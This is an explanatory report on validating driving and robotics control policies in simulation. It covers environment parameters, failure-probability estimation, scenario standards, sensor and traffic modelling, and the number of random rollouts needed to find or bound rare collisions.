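# Validating sequential decision policies across environment parameters

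## Policies, rollouts and environment parameters

In robotics, control engineering and artificial intelligence, a policy is a rule that maps the observations a system has received so far to its next action. Driving software, robot arms and aircraft collision-avoidance systems all use such rules. Engineers call the decisions sequential because each action changes the situation for the next one. Validating a policy means finding out, before people depend on it, how often it fails badly and under which conditions. Most of this work happens in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody and engineers can create conditions such as fog when they need them. Validation is hard because a mature policy fails rarely, sometimes only when several uncommon conditions coincide.

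A policy can be as simple as the rule that the textbook chapter *Policy Validation* gives for an aircraft with another approaching head-on. If the two are within 50 metres of each other in altitude and less than 30 seconds from meeting, the system advises the pilot to climb if their aircraft is the higher one and to descend otherwise. A policy can also be a neural network with millions of weights that turns camera images into steering commands. Both follow the loop described in the textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*. The policy receives an observation, which is often noisy or incomplete, and takes an action, and the environment responds with an effect that may be partly random.

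A rollout, which many papers call an episode, is one complete run through that loop, from a starting state to an end such as a collision or a safe arrival. A simulator is the program that supplies the environment's half of the loop, computing what the sensors return and how the road, the vehicle and the other drivers respond. Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016), in *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control*, treat the simulator as a function that takes a policy and a setting of the environment and returns a score for the run.

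That second input is the vector of environment parameters, θ. *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Paul, Osborne and Whiteson, 2018) defines such variables as features that are determined by chance in the physical world but can be controlled in a simulator. For example, an experimenter can set the wind in a helicopter simulator but not in a real flight. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a test method for robot arms that pick up and place objects, uses eight parameters: friction, the object's mass, its centre of mass, its size, its shape, its placement, the number of obstacles and the noise in the arm's joint positions. In normal operation, the environment draws θ at the start of each rollout from the operating distribution p(θ), which testers estimate from data or expert judgement. The policy does not receive θ as an input, so driving software on an icy road has to act on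 camera images and wheel-speed readings without being given the road's friction.

### What the tester sets and what stays random

Two rollouts with the same θ can end differently. On the same icy road, for example, a distance reading might come out slightly high in one rollout and slightly low in the other. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) separate the starting condition θ, which the experimenter picks, from a random quantity Z, which covers all the remaining randomness in the agent and the environment and which the experimenter can neither observe nor control. If Z takes the value z, the outcome of the rollout is c(θ, z), which equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) apply a similar split to traffic. They draw parameters that describe how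 the surrounding drivers behave, and the simulator then generates a random rollout with drivers of that type.

Which factors belong to θ and which to z depends on what the simulator lets the tester control. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) has the testing algorithm choose a disturbance at every time step. The full sequence of disturbances determines what happens, so nothing is left for z. This gives the tester finer control but a far larger space to search. A lead car that can brake, coast or accelerate at each of 20 steps has 3²⁰ possible sequences, about 3.5 billion, whereas a single parameter for "brakes hard" has two values. However, a yes-or-no parameter cannot express the complex lead-vehicle motion that caused failures of an adaptive cruise control system mentioned in the Stanford AI Lab's overview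 of the survey's methods.

How long a condition lasts is separate from who sets it. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) trains a robot hand in a simulator that draws the physical parameters at the start of each episode and holds them fixed until the end. The simulator also pushes the object at random. It draws a probability between 0.1% and 10% once per episode, then applies a random force with that probability at each time step. A tester who can choose the probability would put it in θ and leave the individual pushes in z.

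Sensor noise can stay fixed for an episode, change at every step, or do both at once. *DeXtreme* (2022), which also uses a robot hand, models a noisy reading as x + δ + ε, where x is the true value, δ is an error drawn once per episode and ε is an error drawn afresh at every step. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), the simulated camera is offset by up to 3 mm per axis for a whole episode, and the object's measured position has an error of up to 3 mm per axis that changes at each step.

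A constant offset and independent per-step noise of the same size test a policy very differently. If the policy averages 100 readings of a steady quantity, the noise shrinks to a tenth of its size but the offset is unchanged. *Nonprehensile Planar Manipulation through Reinforcement Learning with Multimodal Categorical Exploration* (2023) reports that, over 1,000 episodes, constant offsets lowered the success rate of a robot pushing objects across a surface more than per-step noise did. The policy even seemed to do slightly better with some per-step noise than with none, perhaps because the varied readings set off useful behaviour. Readers of a test report therefore need to know whether the error was constant or varied from step to step, as well as its standard deviation.

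### A car following another car

Suppose a policy controls a car that is following another car. The road is icy with probability 0.01, there is fog with probability 0.05, and the lead driver brakes hard with probability 0.02. These conditions are independent and each is fixed for a whole rollout, so θ has three binary entries and eight possible settings. The simulator also draws sensor noise, z, at every step. The car collides in half of the rollouts where all three conditions hold, and never collides otherwise.

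Published work includes parameters much like the third. In *Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning*, Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and Michiardi (2022) give each oncoming car at an intersection a value of 0 if its driver is cooperative or 1 if the driver is aggressive. The policy under test cannot observe this value.

The failure rate at a setting, f(θ), is the share of rollouts that fail when θ stays fixed and only z varies:

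f(θ) = P(c(θ, z) = 1), with θ fixed.

| Road | Visibility | Lead driver | p(θ) | f(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | clear | normal | 0.92169 | 0 |
| dry | fog | normal | 0.04851 | 0 |
| dry | clear | brakes hard | 0.01881 | 0 |
| icy | clear | normal | 0.00931 | 0 |
| dry | fog | brakes hard | 0.00099 | 0 |
| icy | fog | normal | 0.00049 | 0 |
| icy | clear | brakes hard | 0.00019 | 0 |
| icy | fog | brakes hard | 0.00001 | 0.5 |

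The failure probability P_F is the average of f(θ) over the operating distribution:

P_F = Σ p(θ) f(θ), summed over all settings.

If parameters such as friction vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. Here seven of the eight terms are zero, so the failure region is just the last row. That setting has probability 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00001, so P_F = 0.00001 × 0.5 = 0.000005, or one collision in 200,000 rollouts on average.

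Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, define the same two quantities for an aircraft-like vehicle, but count safe landings instead of collisions. They stress that the overall figure holds only for the stated distribution of conditions. In the car example, moving to a region where one road in ten is icy raises P_F tenfold to 0.00005, even though the policy and every value in the f(θ) column stay the same.

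P_F also carries less information than f(θ). A car that collided in five rollouts per million under every condition would have the same P_F as the car in the table, but no failure region. Its engineers would look for a fault that any drive could trigger, while the engineers of the car in the table would look at how it brakes on ice in poor visibility. *Policy Validation* maps the collision probability of the simple climb-or-descend rule for different starting states, which reveals a weakness that a single figure for the whole rule would hide. The risk is high in some encounters with more than 20 seconds left, when the aircraft is climbing and the intruder is below, partly because the rule ignores the aircraft's own vertical speed.

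### Why a good average return proves little

Developers who train policies by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, usually judge them by average return. The return of a rollout is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards discounted. Suppose the car earns 100 points for a rollout without a collision and 0 otherwise, and its true average return is 99.9995. A more cautious policy keeps a longer gap and never collides, but loses a tenth of a point for slow progress, so its average return is 99.9. Average return therefore ranks the policy that sometimes crashes above the one that never does. Jiang and Yang state formally that one policy can have a higher expected reward than another and a lower probability of a safe outcome.

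Other summaries of the return do no better in this case. *Policy Validation* lists the fifth percentile and the mean of the values below it as alternatives to the plain average. The fifth percentile of the car's returns is exactly 100. Only one in 10,000 of the worst 5% of rollouts ends in a collision, so their mean return is 99.99.

If the penalty for a collision is raised to one million points, the true average return falls to about 95 and the cautious policy scores higher. But the tester can only measure the average over the rollouts so far. In a thousand rollouts with θ drawn from p(θ), there is about a 99.5% chance of no collisions, in which case the measured average is a perfect 100.

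Paul and colleagues use the term significant rare events for settings of θ that have low probability but returns extreme enough to shift the expected return. Their examples are certain wind conditions for a helicopter and errors in a robot's estimate of its own position, which can put it much closer to an obstacle than its controller assumes. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. Any policy with a failure probability above one in 100 million per mile then has a negative expected return, and the company would do better not to drive the car at all. An evaluation of such a policy has to include a separate count of failures alongside the return, and the count has to cover the conditions in which failures occur.

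### Three validation tasks

Corso and colleagues divide validation into three tasks. Falsification looks for any disturbance that makes the system violate its safety requirement. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability under the disturbance model. Failure probability estimation computes the probability that a failure occurs.

For the following car, falsification succeeds with the first collision. A tester who happened to try ice, fog and hard braking together would need two rollouts on average to find one. The collision gives engineers a concrete case to study, but it doesn't show how often collisions occur, because one in a setting with probability 0.00001 counts as a success just as much as one on a clear, dry road.

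Most-likely failure analysis also accounts for how probable each failure is. In the example, only one setting of θ fails, so there are no settings to rank. If the car also collided half the time in fog with hard braking on a dry road, the analysis would rank that setting first, because it is 99 times as probable as the same situation on ice. Engineers with time to repair only one fault would start there. The analysis still returns a single case, so it can understate the danger of a policy with many different failures that are each improbable.

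Estimation covers all failures together. In the example, its target is the failure probability P_F = 0.000005, which a regulator or safety board can compare with a limit. For that reason, Corso and colleagues connect estimation with acceptance and certification. Unlike falsification, estimation requires a trustworthy p(θ).

### Treating the system as a black box

The survey defines a system as a black box if its internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. The tester supplies inputs, runs the system and records the outputs. A white-box system is one that engineers can describe analytically or in a formal modelling language, and a grey-box system lies in between. The label depends partly on what analysis is practical. Engineers can prove some properties of a small neural network from its weights, but they generally have to test a network with millions or billions of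 parameters as a black box, even when they know every weight.

O'Kelly and colleagues add that car makers increasingly use suppliers' software and hardware for which they have no internal model, and that faults tend to occur at the interfaces between components. The camera software and the braking software can therefore each pass separate tests while the car fails. For these reasons, O'Kelly and colleagues' simulator sends sensor data to the complete driving system and receives its commands. Sometimes testers cannot see inside the environment either. The Stanford AI Lab describes a test of an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which the testers could not read the simulator's state and could control it only through the seed of its random number generator.

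Black-box testing is general, but it rarely proves a system safe. Formal verification, which works from a known model, can show that no failure exists, though it often fails to scale to large systems. A black-box test would need an impractically large and possibly infinite number of runs to show the same, and in practice each run without a failure only adds some confidence. The tester of the following car has the p(θ) column of the table and can set ice, fog and braking at will, but does not know the f(θ) column at the start and can learn about it only by running rollouts. One safe run with all three conditions switched on would not show that setting to be safe, because only half of such runs end in failure.

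## Choosing the parameters, their probabilities and the definition of failure

In the car example, the three conditions, their probabilities and the definition of failure were given. In a real project, engineers have to choose all of them before the first rollout. Mistakes in these choices are hard to catch later, because running more rollouts can't reveal the effect of a condition that isn't in the simulator.

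### From operating conditions to test settings

Engineers start by specifying the conditions in which the system should work, which the car industry calls its operational design domain. The International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 34503 (2023) provides a common vocabulary for describing these conditions. It groups them into scenery, environment and moving elements, with entries for the road surface, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, lighting and other traffic.

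The engineers' choice of boundary affects the result. If the makers of the following car excluded icy roads, the table would lose its only failing row and P_F would be zero, but the car would still encounter ice. Excluding ice makes the car safer only if the car can recognise ice and stop or hand over control in time, and that ability needs its own test.

Within the boundary, engineers work back from hazards to parameters. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when no component is broken but the sensors or software cannot cope with the situation. In the standard, a functional insufficiency is such a weakness, and a triggering condition is whatever in the scenario sets it off. Under the standard, engineers identify hazards first, then insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and later evaluate known and unknown scenarios. The 2022 edition is still the published one, but ISO began a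 working-draft study on 3 July 2026 for a second edition intended to replace it.

The hazard for the following car is hitting the vehicle ahead. Fog can delay detection, ice lengthens the braking distance and a lead driver who brakes hard leaves less time to respond, so all three become parameters. The same analysis might add conditions that the example leaves out, such as the optical properties of the windscreen in front of a camera or vibration that makes a sensor's output noisy, both of which ISO 21448 mentions.

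ISO 34502 (2022), which applies to motorways and similar limited-access roads, starts from the traffic situation instead of the system. It defines a risk factor as a condition that raises the probability or severity of harm, and a critical scenario as one with at least one risk factor. Separate annexes cover critical scenarios related to traffic, perception and vehicle control, which correspond to the hard braking, fog and ice in the example. Because this analysis depends little on how a particular car works, a regulator can reuse it for several manufacturers, but it misses weaknesses of a particular design, such as an object type that the car's image classifier handles badly. Engineers need to analyse the system itself to find those.

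The resulting list is still a description in words. Later work on driving tests widely uses the three levels of detail set out in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018). A functional scenario describes a situation in ordinary language, a logical scenario gives ranges for its parameters, and a concrete scenario fixes every value. In this report's notation, a logical scenario defines the space of θ and a concrete scenario is a single θ.

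Roboticlab's *Scenario Design*, a course text, gives the example of a car overtaking a slower one. The logical scenario has the overtaking car at 20–40 km/h, the slower car at 5–20 km/h and an initial gap of 10–40 metres. One concrete scenario has speeds of 30 and 10 km/h and a gap of 20 metres, in dry daylight. If the tester varies the speeds in steps of 5 km/h and the gap in steps of 10 metres, there are 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 concrete scenarios. Four of them make no sense because both cars travel at 20 km/h, so neither can overtake. As *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) points out, a logical scenario can therefore include relations between parameters as well as ranges. It can also include probability distributions. These are optional, but ranges alone are not enough to estimate P_F. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) lists time and weather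 among the parameters that engineers can describe with ranges or distributions.

Before a rollout, engineers still have to convert the concrete scenario into a file that a simulator can run and define what counts as passing. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) names OpenDRIVE and OpenSCENARIO as formats for the file. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) notes that a concrete scenario leaves the outcome open because it does not specify the behaviour of the car under test. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a scenario with pass/fail criteria added. ISO 34505 (2025) extends the definition to include the test's inputs, steps, platform and objective.

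Testing only the extreme scenarios is enough only if a car that copes with a hard case also copes with easier ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, checked this on eight openly available autopilots. Most of them lacked either this consistency or a related one, that a car which completes a manoeuvre can also complete it from any point along the way. Tests therefore also need to cover the ordinary middle of each parameter's range.

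### Turning weather and sensor noise into numbers

A simulator cannot use the word "icy". It needs a friction coefficient μ, which limits how hard the tyres can brake. A car travelling at speed v on a level road needs at least this distance to stop:

d = v² / (2μg), where g = 9.81 m/s².

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the distance is about 25 metres if μ is 0.8, a plausible value for dry asphalt, and about 204 metres if μ is 0.1, a plausible value for ice. It is about 102 metres if μ is 0.2, on a road that many drivers would still call icy.

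A single label for all icy roads can therefore hide a pattern. Suppose μ varies between icy rollouts, and in fog with hard braking the car always collides when μ is below 0.15 and never when it is above. If μ is below 0.15 in half of the icy rollouts, the last row of the table still shows f(θ) = 0.5, and the failures look random. The tester should have put friction in θ rather than z, because engineers could use the threshold.

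To simulate fog, each sensor's signal has to be weakened by a different amount. Meteorologists measure fog by visibility, V, roughly the distance over which the air removes 95% of a beam of light. The share that remains after a distance x is about e^(−3x/V). If visibility is 100 metres, a car 50 metres ahead keeps about 22% of its contrast in a camera image. A lidar measures distance with laser pulses that travel out and back, so if the fog weakens the laser as much as visible light, only about 5% of the usual signal returns from the same car. A simulator that adds haze to the camera image but leaves the lidar unchanged would make the policy look safer in fog than it is.

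For sensor noise, engineers can fit a model to recorded errors. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that works on the output of the perception software instead of on raw images. Engineers run the simulator with the perception software switched on and record the error, which is the difference between the true and perceived positions and speeds of all vehicles. They train a neural network that takes the true state and returns a probability distribution over errors, as a weighted mixture of bell curves. The distribution can be wider for a distant obstacle than for a near one, which a single noise level cannot reproduce. With the fitted model, the tester also doesn't need to generate camera images and run the perception software at every step of the later search.

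The method's data come from simulated sensors, so any fault in those sensors carries over to the model. The model also treats the error as depending only on the current state, so the probability of a sequence of errors is the product of the probabilities at each step. Suppose the camera misses the lead car in 10% of frames in fog. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is one in ten billion. If they all come from one persistent cause, such as a patch of dense fog, it could be close to 10%. Such runs matter because a full second without detection can affect a following car, while a single missed frame rarely does.

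If engineers have too little data to fit a distribution, they can specify an upper bound on the error, such as a distance reading never being wrong by more than two metres. They can then test at the bound, both with a constant error in the most harmful direction and with errors that vary. A policy that passes is safe against that constant error at the tested settings, provided that the rest of the simulation is accurate and repeated rollouts give the same result. But a bound doesn't specify how often errors occur, so failures at the bound cannot be counted in P_F without a further assumption. If the bound is too wide, engineers will also spend time testing errors that the real sensor never makes.

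### Representing the other drivers

The lead driver in the example either brakes hard or does not. Testers can describe drivers in more detail with a few continuous parameters. The intelligent driver model, which Moss and colleagues used as one of the policies under test, can also control the surrounding traffic. It calculates a vehicle's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and the closing speed, with settings such as the driver's desired speed and preferred time gap. Engineers can estimate a distribution for these settings from traffic data and, after the test, see which values led to collisions. However, the model only controls speed within a lane, so it cannot represent a driver who drifts across the line while looking at a phone.

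Recordings of real traffic contain behaviour that no one thought to model. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how engineers can identify concrete scenarios in data from a motorway drive and assign them to logical scenarios with matching parameter values. *The ConScenD Dataset* applies this method to highD, a collection of vehicle paths recorded on German motorways, to extract scenarios that suit a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping.

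A collection of recordings can still miss rare behaviour. If one driver in 1,000 does something dangerous, there is about a 90% chance that 100 recorded drivers include no example. Replayed vehicles also follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the replayed car behind may hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Engineers can instead use the recordings to train driver models that respond to the tested car. These models tend to be least accurate in the rare situations that cause accidents, because the training data contain few examples of them.

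The third option is an adversary, a program that controls the other vehicles and adapts to the tested car to make it fail. It can find combinations of moves that appear in no recording, but it can also cause a collision by ramming the tested car. Moss and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring each rollout partly on the probability of its disturbances, which steers the search toward more likely routes to failure. Even so, the share of rollouts that end in a collision under an adversary is not an estimate of P_F, because ordinary drivers do not try to cause collisions. An adversary may also react to information that no human driver would have, such as the tested car's next planned move.

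The parameter model is usually the most convenient choice for estimating P_F, because p(θ) then has a clear meaning. Engineers can check whether the model produces realistic traffic by comparing it with recordings, and can use an adversary to search for dangerous behaviour that the model doesn't cover. If the adversary finds any, engineers still have to judge how often real drivers behave that way.

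### Estimating the operating distribution

Weather stations record how often ice and fog occur, and vehicle logs show how often other drivers brake hard. But p(θ) is the probability that a rollout has parameters θ, so the weather frequencies need to be adjusted for how much people drive in each condition. If roads are icy for 1% of the year and people drive half as much in those hours, only about 0.5% of drives take place on ice. Logs from test vehicles are biased too if the operator keeps the cars in the garage during bad weather, because they then underrepresent those conditions.

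Combining the separate frequencies is harder than finding them. The running example multiplies them, which is correct only if the conditions are independent. In reality, ice and fog can share a cause, such as a cold, still night. The general formula for the failing combination is:

P(ice, fog, hard braking) = P(ice) × P(fog | ice) × P(hard braking | ice and fog).

The vertical bar means "given". If half of icy hours are foggy, the product is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0001, ten times the value in the table. P_F also rises tenfold, to 0.00005, or one collision in 20,000 rollouts.

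A tester cannot detect this error by comparing each parameter with its own record, because fog still occurs in 5% of all hours if it occurs in half of the icy ones and about 4.5% of the others. The tester has to count the hours that are both icy and foggy. Of the 8,760 hours in a year, about 4 would be both under independence, and about 44 if half of icy hours are foggy. A single year of hourly records should be enough to detect a difference of that size, although several years would be safer because such hours come in clusters.

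Braking is harder to check. Drivers might brake hard more often in icy fog because they see obstacles late, or less often because they are already driving slowly. If half of icy drives are foggy, 10,000 logged drives contain about 50 in icy fog. At the assumed rate of 2%, about one of the 50 would include hard braking, which is too few to tell a 2% rate from a 6% rate.

Expert judgement has to fill this gap, and the wording of the question affects the quality of the answer. An expert can more easily estimate in how many of 100 drives through icy fog the car ahead would brake hard than the probability of ice, fog and hard braking together. The estimate should be a range. If it is 1% to 6%, P_F lies between 0.000025 and 0.00015, and the report can state both figures. ISO 34502 has an annex on whether traffic data are sufficient for setting parameter ranges, and ISO 34505 includes a step after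 the tests that evaluates them by their exposure in real traffic. A wrong p(θ) can undermine the final safety claim even when every rollout is accurate, as the section on release decisions explains.

### Defining failure and measuring how close it came

So far, only collisions have counted as failures in the example. Roboticlab's list of outcomes also includes coming too close to another road user, braking excessively and failing to finish the manoeuvre in time. A rollout can pass under one definition of failure and fail under another. Li and colleagues note in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that some test methods check only for collisions, while others include traffic violations or infer danger from a risk index, and that these differences can significantly change the results. In a J-turn study discussed with the grid tests below, a looser criterion reversed the conclusion. Engineers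 should therefore define failure before they see any results.

If the only recorded outcome is whether the car collided, a car that stopped 30 centimetres from the bumper ahead scores the same as one that stayed 30 metres away. A safety margin is a continuous score that distinguishes the two. For the following car, a natural choice is the smallest gap between the bumpers during the rollout, which reaches zero in a collision. Later sections use such margins to guide the search for failures before any has been found.

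Moss and colleagues measure the margin as the distance between the centres of the two road users, and check for a collision separately. For two cars 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, the centres are 4.5 metres apart when one hits the other from behind, but only 1.8 metres apart when their sides touch. A centre distance of 5 metres is therefore a near miss when one car is behind the other, but a comfortable gap when they are in adjacent lanes. A search that minimises this distance may select harmless side-by-side driving over a close call from behind.

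Distance also does not account for speed. A car creeping along one metre behind another is in little danger, but a car 20 metres behind and closing at 20 m/s will hit in one second unless something changes. Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, distinguishes these cases. It does not measure the severity of the collision, for which Moss and colleagues use the closing speed at impact, citing earlier work that found it effective at predicting the probability of death. A tester can record all of these quantities in each rollout with little extra work, as long as the definition of failure stays fixed.

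The project also needs an overall standard of acceptance. ISO 34502 describes two common forms. The first limits how often an undesired behaviour may occur, for example in a given scenario or per hour of operation, which matches f(θ) or P_F. The second compares the system with a reference driver, for example by requiring it to prevent every accident that a competent and careful human could have prevented. This depends on knowing which accidents are preventable.

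### Separating avoidable from unavoidable collisions

Suppose the tested car is travelling at 20 m/s when another car cuts in 20 metres ahead at a steady 10 m/s. If the system needs 0.5 seconds to respond, the gap shrinks by 5 metres before braking starts. It shrinks by another 10²/(2a) metres during braking, where a is the deceleration. Braking can therefore prevent the collision on a dry road, where a is about 8 m/s² and the car needs a gap of roughly 11 metres, but not on ice, where a is about 1 m/s² and it needs 55 metres.

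Whether the policy is to blame for a collision on ice depends on when the rollout starts. A tester who starts it at the cut-in, with the speed fixed at 20 m/s, would classify the collision as unavoidable. One who starts it a minute earlier could classify the same collision as avoidable, because the car could have slowed to 14 m/s for the conditions, and a gap of 10 metres would then have been enough. The collisions in the running example are avoidable, because the more cautious policy from the previous section keeps a longer gap and never collides.

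Li and colleagues argue that many test methods ignore this question and unfairly reject cars for failing tests that no vehicle could pass. In a companion study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) construct tests in which a safe response always exists. They first measure the distance each car needs to brake from a given speed and how quickly it can accelerate. In a typical test, the car must give way to a vehicle that arrives at the speed limit, while another vehicle stands still beyond the crossing point. The method uses the measured limits to calculate starting positions that are as demanding as possible but still leave the car a safe option, such as stopping before the crossing point.

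Any collision in such a test counts against the autopilot. All four AI autopilots showed safety problems, including accidents, traffic violations and departures from the road. The same study found that the Carla Leaderboard, a public benchmark for simulated driving, cannot separate dangers the tested car could have avoided from those it could not, so a low score may partly reflect unavoidable dangers.

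These tests use cases chosen to be hard, so they do not show how often a car would crash in ordinary traffic. Unavoidable collisions also injure people, so a report that leaves them out would understate the risk of using the car. It is most useful to count every collision in P_F and state separately how many were avoidable. P_F then describes the risk on the road, and the number of avoidable collisions shows how much of that risk a better policy could remove.

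The opposite error is a test that is too easy to pass. Li and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a green light at a distance and speed that let it cross without changing its behaviour. A reckless policy passes as easily as a careful one, so passing is weak evidence about either. They recommend tests that the car can pass only by visibly changing its behaviour.

### Common errors and their signs

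Most errors in these choices leave signs that a tester can look for in the rollouts or in a comparison with road data.

| Choice | How it goes wrong | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | The test leaves out a condition that the car cannot recognise | Road logs contain drives outside the tested conditions |
| List of parameters | θ lacks a condition that affects safety | No setting of θ reproduces a known accident |
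| Ranges and labels | One label covers very different values, such as all icy roads | Failures at one setting cluster at particular values of friction |
| Weather model | Fog affects the camera but not the lidar | The car detects obstacles further away in simulated fog than on a test track |
| Sensor errors | The model draws a fresh error at every step | Real logs contain long runs of missed detections and simulated ones do not |
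| Other drivers | Replayed vehicles do not react | Cars hit the tested car from behind without braking |
| Operating distribution | The tester multiplies probabilities of linked conditions | Combinations such as ice with fog occur more often in the records than the product predicts |
| Failure criterion | The test is impossible or too easy | The best possible braking still ends in a collision, or a policy that ignores other traffic passes |
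| Safety margin | The score does not match the outcome | Some rollouts with a collision score better than some without |

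## How many random rollouts are needed

Once the parameters, their distribution and the definition of failure are set, the simplest test is random sampling. The tester repeatedly draws θ from p(θ), runs one rollout and records whether it failed. The share of rollouts that fail estimates P_F. The number of rollouts needed depends on what the tester wants to claim. For the following car, it ranges from about 300,000 to 20 million.

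### Finding a failure, meeting a limit and measuring a rate

If rollouts are independent, the probability that n of them contain no failure is (1 − P_F)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−n·P_F) when P_F is small. The following car has a P_F of 0.000005, so 10,000 rollouts contain no collision 95% of the time. For a 95% chance of at least one collision, the tester sets the expression equal to 0.05 and solves for n:

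n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − P_F)

The formula gives about 599,000 rollouts, but this is only a planning figure because it depends on the true P_F, which the tester doesn't know. A single collision is also weak evidence about P_F, because the upper end of the resulting 95% confidence interval is about 220 times the lower end.

Suppose a regulator accepts the car only if P_F is below 0.00001. The tester puts this limit into the formula in place of the true value and gets about 300,000 rollouts, all of which must end without a collision. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the count is about 3 divided by the limit. The 95% confidence means that if P_F were 0.00001 or higher, at most 5% of such tests would end without a collision. The probability that this particular car meets the limit also depends on what the tester knew beforehand, so it may not be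 95%.

The test is hard on good policies. The following car is twice as safe as the regulator requires, but it gets through 300,000 rollouts without a collision only 22% of the time. The tester can improve its chances by allowing some collisions in a longer test:

| Collisions allowed | Rollouts | Chance that the following car passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 31% |
| 5 | 1.05 million | 57% |
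| 12 | 1.94 million | 82% |

In every row, a policy exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time, but only if the tester picks the row in advance. A tester who plans a test that allows no collisions, sees one and then extends the test to 474,000 rollouts gives the policy a second chance to pass, which raises the pass rate at the limit from 5% to about 7.6%.

Measuring P_F takes far more rollouts than showing that it is below a limit. The standard error of the estimate is √(P_F(1 − P_F)/n), so for a small P_F:

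relative error ≈ 1 / √(n·P_F)

The expected number of failures is n·P_F. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, which for the following car means 20 million rollouts. The 95% confidence interval then extends about 20% to either side of the estimate. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. At one second per rollout, 20 million rollouts take 231 days on one machine, though many simulations can run in parallel. Weighted sampling, covered in the section on importance sampling, can greatly reduce the number of rollouts needed.

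All these counts assume the policy stays the same throughout. If engineers retrain the car after a collision, the earlier rollouts describe only the old policy.

### Choosing between two policies

Rare collisions also matter to a developer who only wants to know which of two policies is better. Suppose policy A, the following car's policy, earns 10 points per rollout and loses 1,000,000 points for a collision. With a collision probability of 0.000005 per rollout, its true average return is 10 − 0.000005 × 1,000,000 = 5. Policy B drives more cautiously, earns 8 points and never collides, so it averages 3 points more per rollout.

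If a developer tests A and B on 10,000 rollouts each, there is a 95% chance that A has no collisions. Its measured average is then 10, and it ranks above B. In most of the remaining tests, a single collision lowers A's average to −90. Over many repeated tests, these results average out to the correct value of 5, but a developer usually runs the test once.

Error bars don't help either, because the developer has to estimate the standard deviation from the same rollouts. If all of them score 10, the estimate is zero and A's lead looks certain. The true standard deviation of A's return is about 2,236 points, so its average over 10,000 rollouts has a standard error of about 22 points, more than seven times the difference between the policies.

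Adding rollouts makes the comparison more reliable, but only slowly. With 100,000 rollouts per policy, B scores higher than A in only 39% of tests, and it takes about 950,000 per policy to rank the two correctly in 95% of tests. Collisions here are what Paul and colleagues call significant rare events, because they halve the return A would otherwise earn.

If collisions are counted separately, 10,000 rollouts without one give an upper limit of 0.0003 for P_F by the rule of three. A's true average could then be anywhere from −290 to 10, which is too wide a range to rank A against B. A is better than B only if its P_F is below 0.000002, and showing that takes about 1.5 million rollouts without a collision.

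Reward and safety can also diverge when failures are common. Jiang and Yang trained a simulated landing controller with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and saved a copy after every million training steps. Reward generally rose during training, but the share of safe landings was 89.8% after 2 million steps, 78.9% after 4 million and 88.9% after 9 million. They tested each copy in at most 100 rollouts, so chance may explain part of the dip, but a developer who looked only at the reward would not have known to check for it.

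### More settings or more repeats

A tester who can afford 10 million rollouts could draw 10 million settings of θ and run each once, or draw 1 million and run each ten times. If N is the total number of rollouts and r is the number at each setting, the variance of the estimate of P_F is:

Variance = [r × Var(f) + E(f(1 − f))] / N

Var(f) measures how much the failure rate f(θ) differs between settings, and E(f(1 − f)) is the average variance of outcomes within a setting. Only the first term grows with r, so one rollout per setting always gives the most precise estimate for a given N.

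In the car example, both terms equal 0.0000025. The variance is therefore 0.000005/N with one rollout per setting and 0.0000275/N with ten, which is 5.5 times larger. This means 10 million rollouts with ten repeats per setting give about the same precision as 1.8 million without repeats. In 10 million separate draws, the combination of ice, fog and hard braking comes up about 100 times and produces about 50 collisions. With ten repeats, the tester draws that combination about 10 times and sees about five collisions each time. The expected total is the same, but the actual total now depends on whether the combination comes up 7 times or 13.

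Repeating rollouts at the same settings also invalidates the rule of three. A policy that fails half the time at a setting with probability 0.00002, and never fails elsewhere, has a failure rate exactly at the limit of 0.00001. If the tester spreads 300,000 rollouts over 30,000 settings, there is a 55% chance that the failing setting never comes up. The policy then passes with a reported confidence of 95%, although the test detects such a policy less than half the time.

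Repeating rollouts at one setting makes sense when the tester wants to know f(θ) itself. After a collision in icy fog, engineers may want to know whether the car fails in those conditions half the time or once in a thousand rollouts. About 100 rollouts at that setting, each with fresh sensor noise, would measure a failure rate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05. These extra rollouts should not go into the estimate of P_F, because the tester chose the setting after seeing a failure.

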